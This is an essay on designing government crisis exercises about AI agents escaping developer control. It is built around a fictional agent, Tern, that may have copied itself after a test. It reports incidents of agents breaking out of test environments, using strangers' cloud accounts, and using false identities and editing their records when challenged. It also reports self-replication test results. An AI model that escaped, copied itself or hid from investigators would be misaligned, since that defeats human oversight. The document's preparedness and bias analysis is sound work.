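No real event covers the fourth link, so the next best evidence is a measurement of whether models can copy themselves. Zhou and Freeman tested this at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly measures its size. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match the stronger ones by the end of 2026.

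A writer can take a result from a capability test and ask what would follow if it held outside the laboratory. This works well for exercises set in the near future, particularly when technical staff will be among the players. But a test measures what a model can do when told to, so the writer still has to supply a reason for it to happen. The results also leave many details for the writer to decide. Zhou and Freeman think a small model spreading across household devices might take days to double its numbers. Over two weeks, one copy becomes four if the number doubles every seven days, and 128 if it doubles every two.

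### Working backwards, filling a grid and imagining failure

In an exercise for hospital managers, the writers might work backwards from a harm, such as three days without access to patient records. They ask what must have happened immediately before it, then before that, until they reach conditions that exist today. This suits players who know the harm well and whose job is to deal with it, whatever the cause. They can check the details of the scenario against real outages. The danger is that the writers, having already chosen the harm, will accept any cause that leads to it. It helps to mark each point where somebody could have interrupted the chain of events and to leave at least some of those points for the players to find.

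When the writers keep inventing the same story, morphological analysis can force them to consider others. The method, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed, involves listing the variables that define a problem, giving each a few possible values and examining the combinations. For the suspected copies, a small grid might look like this:

| Variable | First value | Second value | Third value |
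|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved the model? | The agent | A thief | Nobody, because the suspicious traffic comes from a different model |
| Where is the suspicious program running? | With one cloud company | With several, in different countries | On household devices |
| What is it doing? | Nothing visible | Continuing with a test task | Attacking infrastructure |
| Who knows? | Only the developer | A foreign government | The press |

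Four variables with three values each give 81 combinations. If the writers rule out household devices because the model is too large to run on them, 54 remain. Most are dull or nearly identical, but a few are useful, such as a theft that a foreign government learns about before the developer does. The method helps writers choose a varied set of scenarios, or check that they haven't overlooked an obvious alternative to a single scenario. It can't add a variable that nobody thought of, and it doesn't show which combinations are likely.

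In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that a plan has failed and then explain why. It is more useful when the organisation already has a plan. The government's planners might imagine that ministers ordered a shutdown on Tuesday and that copies were still running on Friday. Each person writes down reasons privately before anyone speaks, because it is awkward to be the first to criticise a colleague's plan. Somebody may write that the cloud company wanted a court order, or that the developer had lost track of one version of its model, as OpenAI did. These are usually failures of organisation rather than technology, so they make good material for a second turn. When there is no plan, the group can instead imagine the failure of something everyone takes for granted, such as the developer telephoning promptly.

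Scenario writers sometimes need a number that nobody has measured, such as how long a large cloud company would take to suspend a suspicious server after an evening call from a foreign government. In structured expert elicitation, several specialists answer the same precise question separately and give their reasons. They then read one another's reasons without names attached and answer again. Suppose seven of them say six hours and the eighth says ten days, because the company's lawyers will insist on a court order. The average is about a day and a half, which none of them believes, so it would be better to use both answers in different runs of the simulation. The method suits quantities close to the specialists' own experience. It is less useful for predicting how an escaped model would behave, because the specialists would be guessing and have probably read the same papers.

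### The running example

The writers combine several of these methods. They use the five links for the structure, the grid for rival explanations, and tests and real incidents for the details. The exercise is for the crisis committee of the country where a fictional AI developer, Larkfield, has its headquarters. Larkfield's agent is called Tern. The writers finish the scenario in early December 2026 for a first run in late January, and this is the starting situation:

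At 7.40 am on Tuesday 9 March 2027, Larkfield telephones the government. The previous Friday, an engineer going through old records discovered that Tern had reached the internet on 17 February, during a test of its hacking ability. On the night of the test, Larkfield's network sent out about as much data as a copy of Tern's model would contain. The records do not show what the data was or where it ended up. On Monday, two cloud companies, one of them abroad, told Larkfield that servers in two customers' accounts had been producing traffic that resembled Tern's. Somebody deleted one of the servers before anyone could examine it, and the customer denies doing it. Larkfield has stopped every copy of Tern that it knows about. It thinks others may be running elsewhere but cannot confirm this. Nobody has reported any damage.

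Four explanations fit these facts. Tern may have copied itself, or a thief may have taken the model. The data may have been harmless test files, and the traffic may come from some other AI model. Or a copy may have got out and since stopped working. The players have to decide what to do before they know which explanation is right, including whether to ask for the remaining server to be switched off. Switching it off might destroy the best evidence of what happened.

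The writers also keep an assumption register, a dated list of what the scenario takes for granted. It separates what somebody has documented from what the writers have extrapolated and what they have simply invented. Each assumption about what AI can do gets an expiry date, after which the writers must check it again before using it. The register for Tern, as of 5 December 2026, might look like this:

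| Subject | Documented | Extrapolated | Invented | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out of a test | OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment in July 2026 | Another developer's agent could do so after companies have tightened their controls | Tern got out on 17 February 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
| Late discovery | The delay was 11 days at OpenAI and about three months for Anthropic's earliest case | A developer that knows about these cases could still miss its own | Larkfield took 16 days | Not a capability |
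| Using outside computers | OpenAI's agents used a stranger's online account for storage from 9 to 13 July | An agent could keep such access for weeks | Tern's traffic appears in two customers' accounts | 31 January 2027 |
| Copying the model | GLM-5.2 and stronger models did this in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests | Tern could do it outside a test | Enough data to hold the model left the network | 31 December 2026 |
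| Where copies can run | A model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of nine types of hardware in Zhou and Freeman's tests | Small models may soon be able to spread across household devices | Tern is too large for that and needs proper servers | 31 December 2026 |
| Speed of spread | No measurement outside tests | A small model might double its numbers in days | There are between zero and 40 copies on 9 March | 31 December 2026 |
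| Hiding | An agent in AISI's tests used false identities and edited its past activity when challenged | A copy might hide from investigators | Somebody deleted a server | 31 January 2027 |
| The developer's own count | OpenAI found another version in use six days after reporting a full shutdown | Larkfield could make the same mistake | Larkfield is unsure of its records | Not a capability |
| The agent's aim | In the 2026 incidents, agents were trying to complete their tasks | A copy might continue its task after the test had ended | None yet | Not a capability |

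The December dates in Zhou and Freeman's forecast for small models fall before the exercise, so the writers will have to look for new results in January. If small models can spread across household devices by then, the players may ask why a copy of Tern couldn't have set up a smaller model to do the same. Zhou and Freeman point out that such a replicator could not be shut off from any central point. Telephoning the cloud companies, probably the first thing a minister would suggest, would then achieve much less. The writers could keep the old assumption to simplify the discussion, but they should tell the players they have done so.

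Readers of the results can also use the invented column to see that a conclusion such as "40 copies would be manageable" depends on a number the writers made up.

### One story or many

Even a story with good precedents is unlikely to come true as written. Suppose each of Tern's five links has a 60% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and those for the last two links are probably much lower. The dates, the deleted server and the telephone call make the story even less likely, although psychologists have found in experiments that added detail can make a story seem more likely.

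The exercise can be worth the ministers' time even if its particular story is unlikely, because they would face much the same problem if a thief had taken the model, if the agent had escaped from a contractor's test, or if a foreign developer had lost track of its own agent. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to a suspected AI system running on servers that the government does not control, each with a 5% chance of occurring over some period. The chance that none of them occurs is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%, even though each one is unlikely on its own.

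Designers should therefore build the exercise around tasks that players would face on many of the routes. They can list the routes, write down what players would have to do in the first three days of each, and count how often each task appears. If 16 of the 20 routes would require an urgent request to a cloud company abroad, the chance of needing to make one is about 56%, on the same assumptions. A problem that arises only if Tern deletes a server has at most a 5% chance of mattering. The deletion can stay in the story, because players need something definite to argue about, but the exercise shouldn't depend on it.

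The common demands should be specific enough that somebody could fail to meet them. For example, participants might have to find the person who can legally ask a foreign company to preserve a server, and reach that person before noon. Almost any emergency requires good communication, so an exercise that ends by recommending it has wasted participants' time.

The 64% figure also assumes that the routes are independent, and they may not be. Suppose all 20 require models that can run for weeks without human help, and there is a 10% chance that such models will exist in time. If they do, each route has a 50% chance of occurring. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one occurring is now only about 10%. If the routes could only occur all together or not at all, that chance would be 5%.

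Counting routes can thus make a narrow set of beliefs look like broad coverage. Planners who prepare for many kinds of influenza, for example, may be unprepared for a pandemic caused by a different virus. The tally of common demands also becomes misleading, because 16 stories that share one doubtful premise are closer to one story than to 16. The writers can check for this by asking whether any single discovery would make most of their routes impossible. If so, the premise it would disprove belongs in the register, and at least one scenario should not depend on that premise. A scenario in which a human thief runs the stolen model by hand would still require the call to the cloud company, but not an AI that can keep itself running.

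### Asking specialists without losing the strange parts

Specialists can catch mistakes in a scenario, but they can also remove what makes it worth playing. If the writers ask a security engineer whether the Tern story is plausible, the engineer may judge it by how closely it resembles past cases. A reviewer using that standard in early 2026 might well have cut the agent that invented people to argue for its code. AISI, which tests such systems, writes that the behaviour was of "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

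It is better to give each specialist only the links in their own field and to ask what would prevent each one. Anyone who objects then has to name an obstacle. In an early draft, for example, Tern rents its own servers. A cloud engineer objects that the bill would go unpaid and the cloud company would suspend the account within days. The writers therefore move Tern into existing customers' accounts, whose owners may not notice the extra cost until the end of the month. The story becomes more believable, and the players still have to deal with a foreign cloud company.

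Another reviewer might object that no agent would bother to delete a server. This is a judgement about how an unfamiliar system would behave, and cloud engineers have no special knowledge of that. The writers can ask what the reviewer would expect the agent to do instead, and perhaps use the answer in another run. But unless the reviewer can point to a measurement or a known limit that rules out the deletion, the writers keep it in the scenario and list it in the register as invented. Reviewers should send their comments separately, so that one eminent sceptic doesn't sway the others.

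The writers can also test the reviewers by including a real but little-known event, with the names removed, among the invented links. In May 2026, for instance, an OpenAI agent that could not find a file left a note in a shared software service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began leaving notes too. A reviewer who crosses this out as fanciful is probably crossing out other things that could happen. To check whether reviewers are too lenient, the writers can plant a mistake, such as a cloud company that hands over a customer's data within five minutes without asking who is calling. If nobody objects, the writers need more demanding reviewers.

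## How scenario writers bias an exercise, and what reduces it

The writers of the Tern exercise can still bias it, even though they have dated their facts, labelled their inventions and sent the draft to demanding reviewers, because an assumption register lists only the assumptions that somebody noticed. Scenario-writer bias is the distortion of an exercise by its writers' beliefs, interests or habits of thought, and each of these needs a different remedy. A second team may supply an explanation the first team missed, but it won't help much if the ministry paying both teams wants a particular answer.

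### Blind spots and familiar templates

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Role of War Games and Exercises* (1987) that no amount of rigour or imagination allows a person to "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". A writer working alone therefore can't solve the problem by trying harder. The Tern writers could add an "anything else" row to their register, but the control cell couldn't play it.

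In the RAND study *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, Brown and Paxson (1975) compared some of RAND's earlier military planning games with what later happened. The games had gone wrong mainly because of unforeseen policy changes and technologies, too few choices for players, and rules that let players develop and retire weapons unrealistically fast. Designers could hardly have avoided the surprises, but they could have offered more choices and slowed the weapons programmes. AI exercises that give players a list of options from fictional staff also risk limiting their choices too much.

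When writers lack an idea of how an opponent will behave, they often borrow a familiar one, which may not fit even a heavily studied opponent. RAND researchers had spent eight years running games about Russia, mostly on the defence of the Baltic states. In mid-2022 they met to work out why Russian forces had fared differently in Ukraine. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes the forces' performance there as relatively poor. The AI agents in the incidents of summer 2026 were trying to finish tests, but writers may portray an escaped agent as a familiar character, such as a patient spy with a secret plan. A committee that has rehearsed against a spy will ask what the agent wants, when it might learn more by asking the developer what task the agent was given.

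### Why a detailed story seems likely

As the previous section showed, a story becomes less likely with every detail the writers add, but people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. In Tversky and Kahneman (1983), *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

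Tversky and Kahneman also tested people more like the officials in a crisis exercise. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that neither group saw the other's question, so nobody could have taken the simpler one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

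Ministers in an exercise are in much the same position, since they hear a detailed story without the plainer version beside it. Gigerenzer and other psychologists had argued that the error shrinks when people count cases, such as how many women out of 100 fit each description. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that people who see both statements may get a clue to the rule, and that counting makes some clues especially obvious. They therefore preferred to give the statements to separate groups, according to *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001). To give ministers such a clue before they estimate the chance of the Tern story, the facilitator can put the story next to a bare statement, such as "a developer loses track of an agent", and ask them to estimate the chance of each.

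Discussion helps less than it first appears to. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the Linda problem to individuals, pairs and groups of three. Without payment for a correct answer, 58% of individuals, 48% of pairs and 25% of trios got it wrong. With a small payment, the figures were 33%, 13% and 10%. If a group succeeded whenever at least one member would have succeeded alone, unpaid pairs would fail about 34% of the time (0.58²) and unpaid trios about 20% (0.58³). The real groups did worse than that, so the improvement may come only from larger groups being more likely to include somebody who sees the answer. One objection, raised in the blog discussion *Incentives, Allies Cut Bias*, is that the study used the easier version of the problem, in which people see both options.

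People sometimes make this error even when money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't be more likely to come up.

Spelling out the ways an event could happen has a similar effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, each of which has a certain amount of support in their minds. If *s* is that support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

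P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

According to support theory, people judge how likely an explanation is by weighing their support for it against their support for the alternatives, and that support tends to grow when somebody divides the explanation into named parts. Students asked about a randomly chosen death in the United States put the chance of natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. Suppose a committee's support for "an AI agent did this" is 2 and its support for "something else did" is 8, which gives the agent a 20% chance. If the briefer describes three ways the agent could have done it and support rises to 4, the chance becomes 33%, although the committee has no new evidence.

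Conversely, people underestimate causes that the writers leave out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. They removed some branches, which should have raised people's estimates for "all other problems" by the combined probability of the missing causes. Even experienced mechanics put only about 22% on this category, when answers to the full diagram implied about 44%. An official who knows computer networks well may be just as slow to notice that an exercise has left out the possibility of a careless contractor.

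Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll had people picture either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election, just before the vote. Each group then tended to expect the result it had pictured. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues had students imagine having an invented disease. This made the students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. An exercise about an AI system that does strange and abstract things might therefore leave ministers less worried than before.

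In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had specialists do scenario exercises on the possible futures of countries such as Canada. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The excess was larger among flexible thinkers, who were better at ordinary forecasting, because they could find something plausible in almost every story.

The results from the forecasters, mechanics and political specialists suggest that expertise won't protect officials from these effects. But none of these experiments followed a crisis committee through a two-hour discussion, and none shows that an inflated estimate would last until the next budget. The distortion also does less harm when officials use an exercise for practice than when they use it to decide spending. A minister who overestimates the chance of an AI agent escaping can still learn whom to telephone,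 but may take too much money from flood defences.

### Real names and background

Detail can make a story seem more likely, but it can also hide the story's most important fact. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) repeated three political survey experiments, changing how much background people read and whether the countries or politicians were real. In one, 4,462 people read that a conventional attack had either a 45% or a 90% chance of success, then considered a nuclear strike. They were more willing to support the nuclear strike when the conventional attack had a 45% chance. This effect did not differ significantly whether the target was in Syria, Bolivia, an invented country called Malaguay or an unnamed one. Telling people explicitly that the situation was hypothetical made no difference in any of the three experiments.

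But a longer story weakened the effect of the success rate. In a trade experiment with 4,491 people, relevant background similarly weakened the effect of which country gained jobs, while irrelevant padding had no significant effect. People who read more background were also worse at remembering the detail the researchers had varied. Famous politicians were the exception to the finding about names. In the third experiment, with 4,039 people, an endorsement by Joe Biden or Donald Trump moved opinion on immigration more than one by an invented politician.

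The participants were members of the public answering alone, and the study tested whether names changed the effect of another fact, not whether they changed overall support. Officials also know things about real countries that matter in a crisis, such as which treaties apply and who answers the telephone at night. The Tern writers can reasonably use real foreign governments but keep an invented company, since players would already have opinions about a famous chief executive. After the briefing, each player should write down what Larkfield has confirmed. If half of them write that Tern has copied itself, the writers have included so much detail that players miss the uncertainty.

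### The argument at RAND

Designers argued about these problems long before AI exercises existed. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts through RAND's internal mail about what crisis games were good for. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts that Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because the issues still seemed relevant.

In Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), *Crisis games 27 years later*, Levine worries that players will come to think a plausible scenario is probable because they have lived through that one and no others. Levine also objects to "ersatz history", meaning scenarios far removed from present events, and "ersatz people", meaning players who differ from the officials they represent. The players' lessons are, in effect, about a world the scenario writer invented, and Levine expects readers to treat them as evidence unless the report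 is worded to prevent it.

Schelling defends games by arguing that some things cannot happen inside one person's head. In his view, a game needs at least two groups making decisions, neither of which knows everything the other knows or has decided, so that they can misread a threat or fail to notice a concession. He also compares a designer to an artist who has hidden a face in a picture and can't judge how hard it is to find without showing the picture to somebody else.

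Jones's more modest answer to the complaint about invented history is that a designer can start with current news and add only future equipment, since many disputes last for years. Jones claims only that this is a better guide to future weapons than some other methods, such as refighting the last war.

Later experiments have largely supported Levine's warning about probability. Schelling's reply doesn't really answer it, because two teams can misunderstand each other realistically in a scenario that will never happen. The reply also doesn't fully cover RAND's Day After exercises, in which everyone advises the same government. The Tern exercise has the same limitation. Its writers could put the foreign cloud company in another room, with its own lawyers and information, and let the ministers find out whether their request makes sense to anyone else. Schelling's point about the hidden face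 applies even when there is only one team, because only new players can show the writers whether a clue is obvious.

### Bosses, players and sponsors

A designer who knows all this may still have to satisfy the people in charge. Drawing on three decades of work on military games, Downes-Martin (2014) warns in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* of interference from the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. These people are rarely experts in game design, even if they once were, and success elsewhere can make them overconfident.

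Downes-Martin watched a senior leader and the sponsor's representative force changes in the middle of a major game, over the director's objections. The analysts could not connect play before the changes with play after them, and lost information that the sponsor needed. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team of players redesigned the game during play, which seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had commissioned it. In both cases, the people who made the changes may have acted in good faith.

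The more worrying sponsor has chosen the answer before the exercise begins. Downes-Martin borrows three warning signs from studies of scientific fraud: the researchers think they know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce the result exactly. All three could easily apply to an AI exercise that a ministry runs once, just before a spending review. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, stress that the signs are reasons to take precautions and do not prove cheating. At best, they write, deception comes from well-meaning people who are sure they are right.

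Downes-Martin recommends that the exercise director interview the sponsor in person early on. On one occasion, staff explained their chief's main objective, and the chief then flatly contradicted them. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they are leaving the post. Suppose the ministry behind the Tern exercise wants a new AI incident agency and doesn't have one because the treasury has twice refused to fund one. The writers then know which conclusion the ministry will welcome, and they should check whether they have favored it by making the existing agencies unusually slow.

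If a superior orders a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage and record in the report who made the change and what effect it had. Downes-Martin and colleagues would also let sponsors play the adversary, but not their own side or the adjudicator, which is good advice when the sponsor is a minister attached to a particular shutdown plan. They also want a game to fit the sponsor's preconceptions as closely as possible, so that the sponsor will accept it, without letting those preconceptions drive the design. That is harder to do. A sponsor who already fears rogue AI would probably accept a rogue-AI scenario too readily.

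### Do loss-of-control exercises assume their conclusion?

An exercise that begins with an AI system out of control cannot test how likely that is. It may also work as advocacy, even if the writers did not intend it to, when the people who write and fund it already worry about losing control of AI and officials leave more worried than they came.

Critics could point to parts of RAND's rogue-agent report as signs of bias. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into the risk of the loss of control", meaning that they focused on this hazard because of its possible size. The report also lists donors including Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of them have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND initiated the research, paid for it partly from its operating income, and states that donors have no influence over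 findings or recommendations. Two colleagues reviewed the report. These are reasonable safeguards against a donor dictating a result, but they can't prevent a shared outlook from influencing which crises seem worth studying.

Withholding the culprit's identity in the first turn was a better safeguard, because it let players argue for China or terrorists. But the players had come to an exercise about advanced AI, and in the report's outline of the first turn, the government is already considering a shutdown "to contain AI agents". All four groups then learned that AI agents were responsible. No group found that it had wrongly blamed an AI system, so the exercise could not show the consequences of a false accusation. The variations that Smith and colleagues propose for future runs would change the defences but keep the same culprit.

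The usual reply is that people can prepare for an event without predicting it, as they do when they hold fire drills in buildings that will probably never burn. Smith and colleagues add that governments are unlikely to deal with advanced AI mainly through laws passed in advance and are more likely to react to crises. Smith and colleagues also designed the scenario to help people prepare for cyberattacks in which humans control the AI.

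This reply works for a particular drill, but not for deciding which drills to hold. A government that uses one of its four exercise days a year on rogue agents has one fewer for ransomware or floods. It needs at least a rough estimate of how likely each event is, however large the possible harm. The incidents of summer 2026 make some preparation much easier to justify, because agents did enter other people's systems without being instructed to. They give much less support to a scenario in which agents seize factories around the world.

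*Intelligence Rising* is more openly persuasive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list raising awareness of catastrophic and existential risks as one of its two purposes. The facilitators report that running the game greatly increased their concern about an AI race, particularly one leading to direct military conflict. They may have learned something real about how rivals behave, but Carroll's experiment suggests that watching people act out such races dozens of times could by itself have made them more worried.

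### Ways to reduce the bias

The oldest evidence for using separate writing teams comes from RAND, whose mathematics and social science divisions each built a simulation of the Cold War in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. This was not a controlled experiment, because the players and the rules both differed, but anyone who had seen only one of the games would have been badly misled. For Tern, a team of network engineers and a team of emergency planners could write separately for a week from the same one-page brief. Where their stories differ, the organisers can see a choice that one team may not have known it was making. The method won't reveal an assumption that both teams share, so at least one team should include people who don't work on AI.

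In a hostile review, someone is assigned to show that the scenario favours a particular policy. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend an independent board with the power to examine everything from the objectives to the analysis. They base this on the experience of a working group of wargamers, not on a trial. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* similarly argues for better representation of opposing teams, because players who want their own team to succeed have a reason to criticise the other side's plans. Writers can also test for bias by giving a reviewer the Tern scenario without its stated purpose and asking which policy the players will recommend. If the reviewer immediately writes "a new AI incident agency", the writers should find out which details prompted that answer.

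The experiments on judgement give more direct support for including several rival causes. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that people who had explained one outcome became less biased towards it after explaining another plausible one. The fault-tree study suggests naming the dull causes too, because players will neglect whatever is left under "other". Tetlock's results show that people can come to see every story as more likely as they work through it. So after discussing whether Tern copied itself, a thief took it, or the traffic came from another model, the players should give probabilities that add up to 100%, including a share for causes that nobody has named.

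At least one run should be a false alarm, and another should be mild. The case for this rests mostly on logic. If every suspicious signal in an exercise leads to disaster, players face no consequences for overreacting. In a false-alarm run of the Tern exercise, the traffic comes from a customer's own AI model, and ministers who order the server switched off stop a company from paying its staff. In a mild run, one copy of the AI gets out but breaks down the same night. The organisers should not tell players beforehand which version they have. They can then judge a policy across all the versions, counting both the real copy that an immediate shutdown stops and the wages it leaves unpaid.

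Publishing the assumptions lets outsiders challenge them, and the assumption register already covers most of this. Downes-Martin and colleagues want designers to state their assumptions, citations and expert advice at every milestone, not only in the final report. But disclosing a conflict of interest can increase bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who were paid more for higher estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A funding statement at the front of a report helps a careful reader, but it doesn't correct the bias in the scenario.

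Recording predictions before play takes little effort and gives organisers something to measure. People often misremember their earlier opinions. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The Tern writers should therefore seal their forecasts of what the ministers will do. If they are right about every decision in every run, they have probably learned nothing new from the exercise, and they may have steered the players without noticing.

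The players should also estimate the chance that an AI agent will run outside its developer's control within the next two years, both before the briefing and after the debrief. If the average rises from 5% to 15%, the organisers can ask which facts changed people's minds. Learning that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is a good reason to revise an estimate, but the deleted server is not, because the scenario's writers made it up.

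## Writing injects that do not decide the outcome

The Tern exercise has a starting situation, but no events after Larkfield's telephone call at 7.40 am. The writers need injects for the next three days, and a careless one could give away the cause, which they worked to leave open. For example, an announcement on Wednesday morning that Tern copied itself would end the participants' debate about the cause, which is the most useful argument they will have.

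### The master list

Organisers keep their injects in a Master Scenario Events List, usually a table with one row per inject. Each row needs at least a time, a sender, a recipient, the content of the message and the decision it should prompt. Massachusetts publishes a *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* that also has spaces for the channel, the objective, and both the expected and actual times, which can differ because discussions overrun and controllers hold injects back.

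The same form has boxes for the players' "expected action" and its "expected outcome". Evaluators testing a plan need these because they have to know what the plan requires. In an exercise meant to find unknown problems, however, the boxes tempt controllers to push players towards the expected answer. Oregon's template for a *Controller/Evaluator Handbook* even lists important expected player actions among the exercise's major events, so a controller who reads "11.30: ministers ask for the server to be preserved" there may feel obliged to make it happen. The Tern writers' master list therefore includes only the question that ministers will face. The writers keep their guesses about the answer in their sealed forecasts.

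A fixed inject arrives at its set time whatever the players have done, while their choices determine whether a contingent inject arrives and what it contains. The control cell also answers players' questions, and those answers can matter as much as any planned inject. Most published exercises rely on fixed injects. Vykopal and colleagues found enough information about format in eight studies, seven of which described a prepared series of fixed injects.

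Writers may avoid contingent injects because they fear having to write too many. If seven injects each have two versions, and each version depends on everything that came before, there are 2⁷, or 128, possible stories. But if each inject depends on only one earlier choice, the writers need just 14 messages. The stories will be a little less intricate, but ministers are unlikely to notice the difference.

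Answers to questions are harder to prepare. A minister may ask what task Tern was working on during the test, and a briefer who improvises "probably looking for passwords" has invented a motive. The control cell should have a fact sheet that includes what nobody in the story knows, and add every new answer to it so that the next group hears the same one. One study in the review by Vykopal and colleagues sorted facilitators' mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In this exercise, volunteering the motive would be an error of commission, and forgetting to pass on Larkfield's reply would be one of omission.

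Players usually have little chance to object to an inject. Missouri SEMA's *Situation Manual*, a template from the state's emergency management agency, tells them to assume that the scenario is plausible and that events occur as presented. This rule saves time in a flood exercise, but when the writers have invented how the threat behaves, it also stops a network engineer from saying that an inject is impossible. The Tern organisers can keep the rule during play and give players sheets to write down objections, which the players then read out in the debrief.

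### How writers steer players

An inject that names the culprit ends the discussion of what happened, so organisers learn nothing more about how players would find out. Organisers sometimes have to reveal the culprit, because a group that spends two hours on attribution will never discuss containment. They can intervene less forcefully by letting the evidence depend on what the players chose to investigate.

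Deadlines make players act before they know enough. If an inject gives ministers 20 minutes to order a shutdown and they act on thin evidence, that is mostly because of the deadline. It helps to give the deadline a cause within the story, such as a cloud company's rule about deleting suspicious servers, and to let players try to move it. Organisers can then see whether ministers seek more time, for example by phoning the company and getting an extra day.

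A menu of options speeds up a short session, but it also reveals what kind of answer the organisers want. The facilitator can first ask for the players' own ideas, have somebody write them down, and then hand out the menu.

Some writers make everything the players try fail, usually to keep the crisis going. Players then conclude that shutdowns don't work against rogue agents, although nobody knows whether that's true. The open-weight model in the FlowGPT exercises was a better complication, because only some of the players' measures failed against it.

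Someone has to write the second briefing of a two-turn exercise in advance, so it's easy not to notice when the crisis will escalate whatever the players do. Ministers then read the same bad news whether they did everything right or did nothing. When the facilitator later asks them to judge their first decisions, they may blame or excuse themselves for a result those decisions couldn't have affected.

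Writers can catch most injects that decide the outcome by asking which player action would prevent each one. If no action would, the writers are deciding the outcome, unless the event happened before the players met or is outside their power, like a storm.

### Robot Insurgency, played four times

RAND's rogue-agent scenario, which Smith and colleagues call Robot Insurgency, contains several of these devices. Four groups played it over two months starting in spring 2025. The first group had two current or former officials among its 14 players, and the second had three among 13. The third was almost all analysts, and the fourth was all officials.

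The first briefing covered the unexplained cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The government was already considering a shutdown of digital systems and military options against the states it suspected. Fictional staff gave the players courses of action to discuss.

The players then learned that AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories, even if they had isolated every suspect data centre on the first day. This is tolerable in an exercise meant to find out what officials lack, but it affects how much we can learn from each of their requests.

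| Subject | What the writers supplied | What the players added |
|---|---|---|
| The culprit | No name in the first turn, then AI agents in the second | Responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI would be incompatible |
| Further attacks | Reports of similar attacks around the world | Not knowing whether more were coming made them favour aggressive and preventive measures |
| Shutting systems down | A government already considering it | Officials don't know which systems to shut down, and foreign companies may have made many of the robots |
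| Communications | Agents throughout the world's digital systems | One group realised that it could not trust the networks its own plan relied on |
| The public | Deaths and widespread disruption | Two groups discussed the public's reaction, and their members disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines |
| China | A threat to every country | All four groups thought cooperation with China vital, and a back channel set up beforehand would help |

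Agreement among all four groups is hard to interpret because they read nearly the same script. Every group wanted ways to counterattack, but the writers had given them an enemy that was seizing factories and wouldn't talk. The disagreement about civilians is more likely to have come from the players, since the other two groups read much the same briefings and didn't raise the subject. The request for a list of vulnerable infrastructure is also good evidence, because the players really didn't know what they would be shutting down, even though the writers may have put a shutdown on the agenda.

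Players also asked for a quick way to tell whose agent had attacked and whether the attack was an accident. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and options for deterring hostile states from exploiting the crisis. They also wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy. Some players in every group argued that defending against AI attacks would require more AI, and asked for a plan to keep developing it during a crisis.

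Smith and colleagues don't list the small changes they made between runs, and the mix of players also changed from run to run. If the fourth group had been much more cautious than the first, nobody could say whether the cause was the officials, the wording of the briefing or the revised menu. The future runs they propose, with quicker attribution or better-protected infrastructure, would test an inject's effect if everything else stayed the same.

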